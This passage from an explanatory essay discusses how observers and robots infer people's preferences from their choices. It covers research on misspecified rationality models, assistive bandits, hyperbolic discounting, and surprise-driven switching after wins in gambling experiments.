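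The guarantee about γ is also weak. Hong and colleagues' grid worlds had five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ = 0.98. If the observer assumes 0.97 instead, their formula limits the divergence between the two rules to 500. The divergence between always taking the same action and choosing among five at random is only 1.6, so a limit of 500 rules out very little. The simulations are better evidence than the formula that small errors usually do little harm in tasks like these.

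### Helping someone who is still learning

Sometimes the observer has to act on what it infers. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for a person who is still learning about her own rewards. In each round she suggests an option, based on the options tried so far and the rewards they gave. A robot sees her suggestion but not the rewards, and decides which option to take. The aim is to lose as little reward as possible compared with always taking the best option. A good robot would steer her exploration, correct her mistakes and sometimes overrule her.

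The robot's only evidence is her suggestions, so its inferences depend heavily on whether she tends to stay or leave after a win. In Nevo and Erev's data, students left the gamble 40% of the time after a +10 and 21% of the time after a −1. Since +10 comes one time in ten, a departure raises the chance that the gamble has just paid +10 from 10% to about 17%. The simulated delta-rule chooser described at the start left 4% of the time after +10 and 56% after −1. A robot that assumed this behaviour would put the chance below 1% and treat her departure as strong evidence of a loss, when it is weak evidence of a win.

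A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021), lets the robot see which kind of reward each option produces. The robot then has to work out how much the person values each kind, which is close to the worked example with +10 and −1. The paper leaves to future work the errors that arise when a person's biases change how she explores.

### Building mistakes into the model

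Another approach is to put a bias into the rule explicitly and estimate it together with the wants. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in two 2015 papers, using biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people put too much weight on rewards that are very close. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the papers showed that assuming noisy rationality can fail when people keep making the same mistake, because the observer takes the mistake for a preference.

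Suppose a lie-in is worth 5 to someone and the benefit of exercising, which arrives a day later, is worth 8. She discounts hyperbolically, dividing each reward by one plus its delay in days. In the morning the lie-in is worth 5 and exercise is worth 4, so she stays in bed. The day before, the lie-in is worth 2.5 and exercise about 2.7, so she sets the alarm. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and sees only the mornings concludes that she doesn't much care about exercise, but one who allows for hyperbolic discounting and also sees her set the alarm can work out that she does.

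The surprise term is the same kind of remedy, and it works only if the observer has thought of the right bias. It would be better to learn the biases from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed a way to do this using demonstrations across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases, as the impossibility result would suggest. The same difficulty applies to the neural networks that predict choices in bandit tasks. A network could learn that people leave after a +10 without showing whether they wanted the +10.

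Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some irrational behaviour makes wants easier to infer than optimal behaviour does, provided the observer knows what kind of irrationality it is. Someone who always takes the better option does so whether it is better by 0.1 or by 100, so her choices reveal only which one she prefers. If she makes more mistakes when the options are close, her choices also reveal how much she prefers it. By the same reasoning, a person who is more likely to leave after a bigger surprise reveals something about what she was expecting.

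The benefit depends on the observer having the right model of the person. When Chan, Critch and Dragan had the observer assume that every person was Boltzmann-rational, the damage to inference was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. The observer assumes that she has seen both and concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

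### Testing inference on people who switch after a win

It is unclear whether anyone has tested value inference on surprise-driven switching. Hong and colleagues studied a similar case, simulated players who were still learning, but those players differed only in how much they had practised, and none left an option because it had just given a high reward.

AI developers often use an exponential rule to infer what people want from the ratings they give, assuming that a rater is more likely to prefer the answer with the higher reward. The +10 result has little direct bearing on this method, because a rater usually compares two finished answers and moves on to a different pair, so she has no option to abandon after a pleasant surprise. The general results about misspecified rules are more of a concern for this method, since raters have biases too.

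Bandit tasks would suit a direct test, because the experimenter can pay for points and so be fairly sure that people prefer +10 to −1. Researchers could fit two models to the same people's choices, one with a surprise term and one without, and count how often each recovers that preference. For the test to be meaningful, they would estimate the surprise term from one set of gambles and use it on another. In the students' data, the contradiction returned when the term estimated from the gains was applied to the losses.
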